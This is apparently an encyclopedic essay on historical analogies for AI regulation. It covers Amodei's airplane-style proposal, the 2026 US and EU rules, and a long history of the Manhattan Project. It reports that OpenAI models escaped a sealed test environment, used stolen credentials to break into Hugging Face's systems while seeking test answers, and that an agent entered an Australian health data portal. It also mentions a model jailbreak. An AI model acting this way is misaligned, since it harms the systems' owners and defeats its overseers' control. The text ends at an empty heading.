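# Historical analogies for governing AI: the Manhattan Project, nuclear energy, cars and fashion

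## How past technologies are used as models for AI rules

People who argue about how to govern artificial intelligence often compare it with older technologies, such as nuclear weapons, power reactors, cars, aircraft, medicines and clothing factories. From these comparisons they draw conclusions about who may build AI and who should check the work. A precedent here is a past technology, institution or event that someone offers as a guide to governing AI. The choice of precedent affects the conclusions, and someone who compares AI to a car will usually favor lighter rules than someone who compares it to plutonium.

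Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering a question about chemistry. Developers train these models by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Developers often measure the computing power involved, known as compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic calculation. Very few companies can pay for training at this scale. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five; the most often named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell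 access, while others release "open-weights" models, whose weights they cannot take back once published.

Four ways of checking on an industry come up often. Under licensing, nobody may carry out an activity until a public authority has approved it, as with new medicines in most countries. Under self-certification, the maker declares that a product meets the legal standard and puts it on sale, and the regulator checks afterwards, as with new cars in the United States. In a third-party audit, the inspector belongs to neither the company nor the government, though the company often pays for the audit. Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members. Real systems mix these approaches. For instance, American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that makes and enforces the rules of the trade and is supervised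 by a government agency.

### Warnings, templates and cautionary tales

Sometimes a precedent is only a warning about danger. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI resets the geopolitical game board "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". The comparison shows how high he thinks the stakes are, but it gives no guidance on which agency should inspect what.

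A template is more specific because it proposes building a new institution modeled on an existing one. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reported that Amodei said in August he supports a FINRA-like entity for AI. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the same model with the industry. Calls for a government "Manhattan Project" to build advanced AI, or for an "IAEA for AI" modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, also use templates.

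Then there are cautionary tales about bad regulation. David Sacks, an investor who used to be President Trump's AI czar, dismissed the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI". The DMV is the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans get their driving licences, and it is a byword for slow service. Sacks predicted long queues of models waiting for approval, and a handicap against China. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, gave the natural reply. Most people like the idea that drivers need licences and cars need inspections. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants in spite of its food safety rules, and the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on nuclear material. Fair enough, though none of this tells anyone how long the queue for AI models would be. (The DMV doesn't approve car designs at all, so Sacks's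 joke is about a different part of the car system from the part that an AI regulator would copy.)

The same precedent can serve as both a model and a cautionary example in one text. Amodei lists drugs among the technologies whose regulation AI should follow. Two sections later, he complains that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and he warns that a surge of AI-designed medicines will overwhelm it. His explanation is that AI itself brings new dangers very quickly, while the rules for medicines assume slower invention and a high rate of failure. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why an AI agency modeled on drug regulation would act any faster.

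### Amodei's airplanes

The essay is worth going through in order, because Amodei says outright that his rules follow from his choice of precedent.

He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a law written then could easily have missed the real ones. Inside Anthropic, he had seen that when the company gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the items that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance work. So Anthropic backed transparency laws, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. He changed his mind because of evidence of danger, above all from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that in his words "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

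He now thinks that the best comparison, "at least at the current stage of the exponential", is with cars, airplanes or drugs: products that a modern economy needs and that can kill large numbers of people if someone designs or operates them badly. From there he goes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. His proposal has these main parts:

- A qualified third party must test every model above a threshold of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over the system, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
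- The government may block or reverse a release if the risk is unacceptable. It may use this power only for those four risks, and the law must guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
- The testers may be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
- Developers must protect their weights against theft and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

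He also expects the comparison to airplanes to stop fitting. The most powerful systems may, "perhaps relatively soon", look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as a whole. He thinks more aggressive measures may then be necessary, but he doesn't name them because he believes lawmakers shouldn't get ahead of the evidence.

So in the same essay, Amodei supports one level of control for a technology like airplanes and a stricter one for a technology like plutonium. The choice of analogy matters even within his first list, which includes both cars and airplanes. American carmakers certify their own cars, whereas aircraft manufacturers need the FAA to approve a new design before airlines can fly it. If Amodei had compared AI only to cars, he could have reached a much weaker rule.

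The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay gives figures for who would fall under the rules, which the essay itself omits. The obligations would apply to a developer whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A young company that managed to train a very large model on a small budget would therefore be exempt, and Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capabilities may make more sense once dangerous models become cheaper to train.

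A covered developer would have to publish a safety framework, a "system card" of test results for each significant new model, and a risk report at least every six months. It would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and the unredacted reports, and would be free to publish its disagreements.

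On blocking, the framework is softer than the essay. Anthropic offers "a range of options" and adds that policymakers could begin with a lighter-touch model. In the option it works out most fully, an agency reads the published reports and looks for four kinds of violation:

- the developer has not completed the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
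- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards running.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Lawmakers could also require the agency to go to court for each of these remedies instead of acting on its own judgement of the risk.

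This option differs from the FAA's approach because developers would not have to wait for a certificate before a release. It looks more like self-certification with compulsory outside auditors and a strong regulator that acts afterwards. OpenAI's plan, which came out eight days before Amodei's essay, is roughly the opposite. Khan points out that it would make evaluation before release compulsory, but the evaluator, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could not stop the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

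### Does the proposal suit Anthropic?

Critics suspect that Anthropic, a leading company, wants rules that only leading companies can afford. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape rules that then protect them from competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted this accusation on the day the essay was published, and noted that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Sacks has since made the accusation repeatedly. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, made it at length in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), where he compared Anthropic's role to letting the makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generic ones. He argues that only rich companies could pay for independent testing, and that a ten-person start-up could never staff a complex compliance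 regime.

The start-up is a poor example, since Anthropic's thresholds would exempt it. Amodei defends himself on the same grounds, saying that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. But exempting small firms doesn't remove the problem. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it tries to enter the frontier tier. Anthropic's plan has one too, though a start-up would reach it fairly late.

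Miller's argument is stronger for open models. If the agency orders a developer to restrict a model already in use, a company that runs the model on its own servers, as Anthropic does, can comply quickly. A company that has published the weights can't, because it doesn't control the copies. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weights models, but a power to reverse releases still burdens them more than closed models. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to read its thresholds and remedies closely, but it is little evidence on whether the four risks are real.

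Events also complicated the argument about capture. In June, the month of the essay, the US government used export controls against Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), officials cited a "jailbreak" in Fable 5, a way to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious it was and argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The models stayed offline for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials then made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. So the government had already blocked frontier models without a licensing law or an agreed test for what counts as unsafe. Sacks could cite this as an early example of the queue he describes,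 and Amodei as the reason to put the government's power in writing and limit it.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

The danger became less hypothetical in July. OpenAI admitted that two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research system, had broken out of a sealed test environment. According to Nolan, the models found a previously unknown software vulnerability, used it to reach the open internet, and then used stolen credentials and further exploits to get into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI said at the time that the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's testing.

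The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions another case, in which an OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public healthcare system.

The airplane comparison fits the Hugging Face break-in poorly. One of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check at release would not have caught it. Unlike an aircraft that is still being designed, a model can do damage while its developer is testing it. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Some experts whom Nolan mentions suggested an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with verification on both sides.

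### The law in December 2026

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) noted on 2 December that the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. It has requests and promises instead. In an executive order of early June, Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). At the end of September he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) found that this order places no obligation on private companies, and the White House Accord that the leaders of six technology companies signed the same day is voluntary. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director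 of National Intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its task, which *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) describes as coordinating federal efforts to keep America in the lead, is not regulatory.

The states have gone further. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, is in force, and lawmakers in New York and Illinois have passed similar measures. The main dispute now is whether Congress should override such laws. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, ten times Anthropic's compute figure. It originally barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published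 an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes when Lau, Frame and colleagues published *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and take control in January. Frontier safety bills have supporters in both parties, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

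The European Union has a statute, the AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers don't need a licence to sell their models, so the arrangement is closest to self-certification. Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Three weeks later the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

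Lawmakers have postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. For frontier models, much will depend on staffing. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates these models had 36 people.

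## The Manhattan Project: secrecy and government control

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army ran it in secret from 1942 to 1946, with British and Canadian help, and in August 1945 American aircraft dropped two of its bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People who want a government to take charge of advanced AI often call for "a Manhattan Project for AI". They can mean a race against China, military-grade security around private laboratories, or a crash programme of safety research. The original project was state-owned, very expensive and extremely secret, and most of the AI proposals share only some of these features.

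### The physicists' publication ban

Scientists began keeping secrets about uranium before any government asked them to. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, and physicists soon realised that this process, fission, might release neutrons, which could split further nuclei. If each fission set off more than one other, the reaction would grow explosively. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and now worked at Columbia University in New York, wanted to keep the measurements out of German hands. In March 1939 he and Edward Teller argued with Enrico Fermi, who thought they should publish. After a long discussion Fermi gave way, on the grounds that this was a democracy and the majority was against him. Within a day or two they learned that a French team under Frédéric Joliot had already published, so their decision no longer mattered.

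Szilard's circle kept trying, enlisting the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and asking other laboratories to withhold their papers voluntarily. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the project, the leading American and British physicists agreed but Joliot refused, apparently because the Physical Review had printed a letter on the subject that was submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, a member of the French team recalled that they kept publishing until about September 1939. The plan failed because of Joliot's refusal, and most papers came out as usual for another year.

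Silence also had a drawback, because the discovery of fission promised to transform industry as well as threatening to transform war, as Weart points out in *Scientists with a secret*. Nor could silence hide the possibility of a bomb, which *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how Americans reacted to the discovery, describes as common knowledge in 1939. Physicists could still keep only the practical details to themselves.

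Physicists became better at keeping fission research secret from 1940. In April, Gregory Breit proposed a committee to screen papers on fission before journals printed them. Around the same time, Fermi found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a cheap material for slowing them down in a reactor. A senior colleague persuaded him not to publish the measurement. In Germany, Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong, and the German project gave up on graphite and depended on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Some think German officials knew that impurities had spoiled Bothe's result but found pure graphite too expensive. In May 1940, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, asked Szilard whether he should withhold a letter about uranium-238 that pointed the way to plutonium. Turner thought the idea was probably too wild to matter, but he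 held the letter back until 1946.

Voluntary secrecy about fission research failed in 1939 but mostly worked in 1940, when France was falling and nearly everyone outside Germany with useful results feared the same enemy. AI developers who wanted to withhold dangerous research would be in a position closer to that of 1939, because there are capable groups in rival countries and several companies publish their models as a matter of policy.

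### From a letter to an Army district

In the summer of 1939 Szilard also drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, warning that uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be building them. Albert Einstein signed it because Szilard thought Einstein's name would get more attention. Roosevelt replied on 19 October that he had set up a committee of civilians and military officers to study uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). The committee's first grant was $6,000.

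Large-scale funding came only after the United States entered the war. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* dates Roosevelt's tentative approval of a bomb to January 1942 and his final approval to that December. In between, the Army Corps of Engineers took charge and put General Leslie Groves in command. The Corps names its districts after places, and the first headquarters were on Broadway, so this one became the Manhattan Engineer District. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, explains that most of the work soon moved to Tennessee, but Groves liked that the name revealed nothing.

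Groves didn't know which route to a bomb would work, so he funded more than one. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, factories separated the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. At Hanford, in Washington State, reactors turned uranium into plutonium. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the weapons. Los Alamos is the most famous site, but Wellerstein puts its staff at a couple of thousand at most, out of 125,310 people on the payroll at the project's peak in June 1944. Turnover was high (about 20% a month among builders at Hanford), and he estimates that roughly half a million people, or about one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended.

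The Army first estimated that the Manhattan Project would cost $148 million from 1942 to 1944. By the end of 1946, it had cost $2.2 billion. The B-29 bomber cost more, about $3 billion, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, but by one estimate the bomb project was using over half of the Army's construction labour and steel in 1943.

### What each person knew

Groves wanted each worker to know only what the task required, a rule known as compartmentalisation. The vast majority of the staff had no idea what they were making. The Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* quotes Bill Wilcox, a chemist at Oak Ridge, who was told "Secret! Secret, secret, secret!" when he asked at his job interview what he'd be working on.

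This secrecy made the work less safe. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later told how a colleague visited Oak Ridge and found staff storing uranium in quantities that could have started a chain reaction. Nobody had told them about the danger, because they were not supposed to know what the material was for. Oppenheimer had to insist that they learn some physics so that the plant could run safely. At Los Alamos, he had already persuaded Groves to let scientists from different groups discuss each other's problems at a weekly meeting.

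Most members of Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for. Groves wrote that the Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque. The Congressional Research Service, following Groves and others, writes that these leaders still knew nothing about the project's purpose, but according to other histories, a few were told in confidence that the money was for a new kind of bomb. From 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy or "atom smashing", but it had no power to punish them if they did.

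### What the secrecy achieved

Secrecy about the project worked very well at home. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes its labour force as "comparable in size to the American automobile industry", yet Americans did not learn of the project until August 1945. Even Harry Truman, as vice-president, knew almost nothing about it until Roosevelt died that April.

Soviet intelligence knew much more. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens, and David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied information separately. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov also noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this silence probably meant a secret weapons programme. The Soviet Union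 tested its first bomb, a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, on 29 August 1949.

Security officers were also poor at judging who was a risk. Fuchs, a Soviet spy, passed his checks. Yet a military intelligence report of August 1940, reproduced in the New York Review of Books, advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work. It absurdly described Fermi as "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard as "very pro-German".

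Historians usually think that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. It didn't save more because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and assemble an enormous workforce; Wellerstein has seen estimates of about 600,000 people. By contrast, a spy who copies an AI model's weights takes the finished product. An AI project would therefore need much better secrecy than the Manhattan Project had, and physical obstacles would slow a rival less if that secrecy failed.

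### Scientists who objected

Most of the scientists had joined because they believed they were racing Hitler, but there turned out to be little or no race. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* calls Germany's bomb project "a dud", although nobody on the Allied side could be sure of this at the time. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 when he concluded that there would be no German bomb. He was the only scientist to resign on ethical grounds.

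In June 1945, after Germany had surrendered, a committee of scientists at the University of Chicago under James Franck wrote a report urging the government not to use the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan. They suggested demonstrating it on an uninhabited site, and predicted that a surprise attack would lead to an arms race and a loss of American moral authority. The question went to a panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, who advised the government's Interim Committee on the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the panel recommended on 16 June using the bomb against Japan. In July Szilard got 70 signatures on a petition to Truman. The signers asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after hearing detailed terms, and to weigh the moral responsibility himself. The petition went through Army channels and never reached him.

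Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* treats this as a case of secrecy suppressing dissent, which is about right for the petition but only partly right for the Franck Report. Officials received the report, and informed scientists considered the alternative but decided against it. Secrecy did harm by limiting the argument to a few dozen people with clearances, so no newspaper could report it and no member of Congress could ask about it.

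The scientists had more success once they could speak in public. In November 1945 veterans of the project founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, the forerunner of the Federation of American Scientists, which recounts the founding in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Its members lobbied against a bill that would have left the Army with a large say over atomic energy, and Congress created a civilian commission instead.

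This history complicates the common comparison between AI executives and Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer ran a laboratory for the Army. He could advise on the use of the bomb but not decide it, and when he later opposed the hydrogen bomb, the government took away his security clearance. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei decide when to release their companies' models, unless the government stops them. Amodei has compared himself to Szilard instead and recommends a history of the bomb to his staff, according to Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of an essay in Foreign Affairs. He presumably has in mind Szilard's warnings to the government about the danger, but Szilard also helped start the project and then could not stop it.

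Writers draw opposite lessons from the Manhattan Project about how much influence scientists have. Martin and Halina think that technical experts usually have little influence over how others use their inventions. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argues that the project proves scientists have considerable influence and therefore responsibility. Both can be true at different times. In 1940 a single physicist could withhold the measurement that showed a reactor was practical. By June 1945 the Army had its plants and nearly had its bombs, so it no longer needed the scientists' agreement.

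### The law of 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned wartime secrecy into permanent law. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body that took over the project's plants and laboratories, and it gave the government ownership of all fissionable material. It also established a legal category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided could be published without harm.

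Unlike ordinary classified information, restricted data was secret without an official having to classify it, so lawyers call it "born secret". In principle, a professor who worked out a weapon design alone from public textbooks could not legally share it. The worst offences, such as passing data to a foreign power to harm the United States, could carry the death penalty. The Act also stopped most sharing with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

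Keeping information about the bomb secret proved difficult early on. The government itself had published the Smyth Report, which contained a good deal of general technical information, six days after Hiroshima. In early 1946, before the Atomic Energy Act passed, a group of physicists offered the publisher McGraw-Hill a book about the bomb that they had worked out from the Smyth Report and the open literature. They argued that any physicist in any country could have done the same, but nobody was sure whether printing the book was legal. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

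Congress loosened the rules for civilian reactors in 1954, but the born-secret category still exists for weapons. In 1946 the rule restrained few outsiders because the government already owned nearly all the laboratories and material that mattered. A born-secret rule for AI training methods would have to cover much more, since thousands of people in universities and companies work on these methods and much of what they find has ordinary commercial uses. Many of them would hold state secrets without knowing it.

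### Three AI plans with one name

The best-known proposal is for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first of its 32 recommendations. The Commission defined AGI, MeriTalk reported, as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain. It wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it asked the Pentagon to give the project priority for supplies. But it gave no specific investment strategy, as *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* noted, and critics thought it had little evidence that China was running such a race. The plan copies the urgency, public funding and priority for materials of the 1942–45 project, but not its state ownership.

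The Trump administration adopted the Manhattan Project analogy. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports that his department later posted, "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". This language led to the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and directs the Energy Department to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models for research. Private companies are partners in the effort. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, had pitched a similar platform in *AI-for-Science* as a "Manhattan Project for the AI Era".

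Two of the laboratories in the Genesis Mission, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, date from the Manhattan Project, but the comparison is otherwise mostly rhetoric. As CAFE, a legal commentary site, points out, the wartime government owned its bomb and built it to win a war that Congress had declared, while the Genesis Mission works with private partners on commercial terms that have yet to be settled. The mission also has no single goal that would mark its completion.

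Other people want AI development to have security like the Manhattan Project's. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that private laboratories may be close to building superintelligence, and that all of the leading ones are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or other access inside them. It argues for deeper government involvement in protecting their work from theft and sabotage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, predicting that fear would lead the US government to involve its security agencies heavily in AGI development around 2026 or 2027. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that one can accept his premises about the speed and military importance of AI and still doubt that they will lead to a government takeover.

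Events so far support the doubters. The government delayed frontier models in the summer of 2026 and created the Super Intelligence Force in October, but private companies still own the laboratories and the weights. Government custody would use the vetting, closed sites and compartmentalization of 1942–45, which did not stop Soviet spies.

A "Manhattan Project for AI safety" is the loosest use of the name. Samuel Hammond, an economist, proposed one in Politico in 2023. He wanted the leading companies to disclose their plans to the government in confidence, work together on safety research, and test risky models in secure, government-owned data centres. Joon Baek, a software engineer, observed in an essay for ORF, an Indian think tank, that the phrase spread that summer with the film *Oppenheimer*. This version resembles the original project in its concentration of talent and its public money.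 Secrecy fits this version worst, because safety researchers at rival companies and in rival countries would be more useful if they could read the results.

### The sums

The project's budget makes it possible to check how large a modern copy would be. The Congressional Research Service puts spending in the peak year at 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced. It gives that year as 1946, which must be an error. The monthly accounts that the historian Stan Norris copied into a comment under Wellerstein's article show spending of $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946. GDP was a little over $220 billion in both years, so only the 1944 spending comes to 0.4%.

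In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a calculation for the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) applied the same share to the current American economy and got about $122 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), who adds up their guidance to investors in *Follow the CAPEX*. The middle of that range is almost exactly six times $122 billion. Their capital investment in the third quarter alone, at over $210 billion, was well above the $122 billion equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak year.

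The comparison is rough, because some of the money goes on warehouses or on data centres abroad, and the four companies are competing with each other. But correcting for this would not close the gap, and Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion. In 2019, Martin and Halina could object that no AI project had anywhere near Manhattan-like funding, but that objection no longer holds.

Private companies already spend this much, but Berg and Ho argue that a government project would concentrate the resources. They start with $244 billion a year for three years, which is the share of GDP that NASA received at the height of the Apollo Moon programme and twice the Manhattan Project's share. (The Congressional Research Service, counting Apollo without the rest of NASA, gets only 0.4% of GDP.) They assume that four-fifths of the money buys hardware, that chips give 30% more computing per dollar each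 year, and that the project runs all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their capacity, using a less precise number format that doubles the speed. This yields about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP for a single training run. Spending at the Manhattan rate would yield half as much, or about 6 × 10^28 FLOP.

They then made another estimate by projecting how many Nvidia chips the United States would own anyway and assuming that one project got nearly all of them, the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, a standard AI chip of the time. This gave 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average.

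Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the existing chips would alone bring progress forward by about a year. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to put the project first in line for power equipment, much as Groves used the wartime AAA priority rating. Berg and Ho give good reasons for doubt. A national project might come with a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, and very large training runs need trial runs that take time whatever the budget. Still, the calculation shows that the race plan is mainly a plan to merge companies' computers, although its supporters talk more about the money.

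### Goals, owners and customers

Martin and Halina's main objection is that the Manhattan Project worked on a problem with a clear end point. Physicists had worked out most of the science by 1942. The remaining task was to make enough fissile material and bring it together fast enough, and after the test in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 everyone there knew they had succeeded. There is no agreed test for AGI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, whereas the strategic value of AI rises by degrees.

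Supporters can answer that a project only needs a target, such as a training run of a given size, and that Los Alamos also had to change course when plutonium proved unsuitable for its simplest bomb design. That is a fair reply for the race plan, although a project without a clear endpoint has no obvious date on which its emergency powers should end. The reply is weaker for the safety version, because no single test can prove that a model is safe in the way a detonation proved that the bomb worked.

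AI also differs from the Manhattan Project in who owns it. Poneman (2024) writes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the main actors, patents and investment in AI are all in the private sector. An opinion piece in Mint calls the two projects polar opposites for this reason, because the government started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science. Private companies did much of the work in the 1940s too. DuPont built and ran Hanford, and a subsidiary of Union Carbide ran one of the Oak Ridge plants, but these companies worked under contract and didn't own the product. A government that wanted the same arrangement now would have to buy or seize some of the most valuable companies in the world, or pay them to work on terms they could refuse.

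The market is a related and probably worse difficulty. The government was the bomb's only customer, whereas AI companies need customers all over the world to pay for the data centres. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks this separates the present from the Manhattan Project, and he cites a colleague's remark that winding the project down would not have crashed the stock market. Winding down AI development might crash it now. After the four companies reported their third-quarter results in October, they lost $900 billion in market value in one day, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). But the investors who sold were worried that the companies were spending too much, so the market doesn't always push companies to go faster. A government could also take over only the training of the most capable new models and leave the trade in older ones alone, if it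 could withstand the companies' complaints.

### Rivals and dissenters

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke the rival it was meant to beat. China would not sit still while the United States tried to build a decisive weapon. It would steal what it could, speed up its own programme, or sabotage the American one, by cyberattack at first and perhaps eventually by striking data centres. They expect the United States to do the same to a Chinese project, and they call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". (Schmidt, a former head of Google, also founded the think tank that wanted a Manhattan Project for AI in science. The two positions are compatible, since a science platform is a long way from a bid for superintelligence, but the shared name doesn't help anyone to see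 that.)

Their argument that a large AI project would be visible is hard to rebut. In 1943 Groves could hide whole towns. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes how the institute, which is not very large and is not a spy agency, tracks the construction of big data centres from satellite images and building permits. Nobody will hide a site that draws more power than New York. An AI project could still conceal its methods and results, which may be the worst combination, because a rival would see the scale of the effort but have to guess its purpose.

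The usual answer is that China will race whatever the United States does, so holding back gains nothing. The history of 1939–45 is a reason to ask for good evidence of this, because the American scientists were sincerely sure about Germany and turned out to be mistaken.

Secrecy would also limit what AI workers can say. The employees who signed the July statement on slowing AI development could do so openly. In a classified programme, staff who published warnings based on their work could go to prison, as Szilard's signatories could have if they had taken their petition to a newspaper. Defenders of custody can promise protected channels to Congress, which would be an improvement on 1945. But the Franck Report did reach the officials in charge through the channels that existed then, and the scientists still had almost no influence until they could address voters.

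### Command, safety and Einstein's regret

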